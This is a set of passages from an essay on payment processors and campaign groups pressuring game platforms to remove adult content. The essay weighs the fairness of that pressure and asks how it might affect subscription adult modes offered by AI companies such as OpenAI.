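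Critics charge that such pressure bypasses fair procedure. No court or vote had banned the games that Itch.io hid. Their developers had no hearing and nobody obvious to appeal to, because each company could say another was responsible. The pressure also favours well-organised groups over those with more members or better arguments, so a small group can gain a veto by persuading a business that others depend on.

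The campaigners can reply that refusing to take part is also a freedom. The owners and staff of a payment company may not want to earn a fee from a game about rape. Collective Shout published a letter and asked supporters to complain, and Mill would have allowed both.

This is a good defence of the campaigners but a weaker one of the card networks. A shop that neither Visa nor Mastercard will serve loses many of its customers, so a joint refusal can work almost like a ban. We don't let an electricity company cut off a house because it dislikes the books inside. Card networks may have better reasons to refuse some sales, such as fraud or frequent payment disputes. But they have so much power over lawful trade that they should at least publish clear rules, identify the works that break them and hear appeals.

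A company selling an adult mode by subscription would face the same uncertainty. Helen's love story would probably pass a rule against patently offensive material, but the dark and violent fiction that Grok's instructions allowed is closer to the games Steam removed. A cautious company that couldn't be sure what its payment processor would accept might ban both, as Itch.io hid every adult game.

Ruth might not be satisfied if OpenAI stopped writing the stories only to protect its card payments. She wants the company to agree that it shouldn't write them, and without that agreement it might start again once the pressure eased. Her opponents could also use the same method against her. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against banks that drop customers over their religious or political beliefs or their lawful business, after conservatives complained that banks had done this to them.
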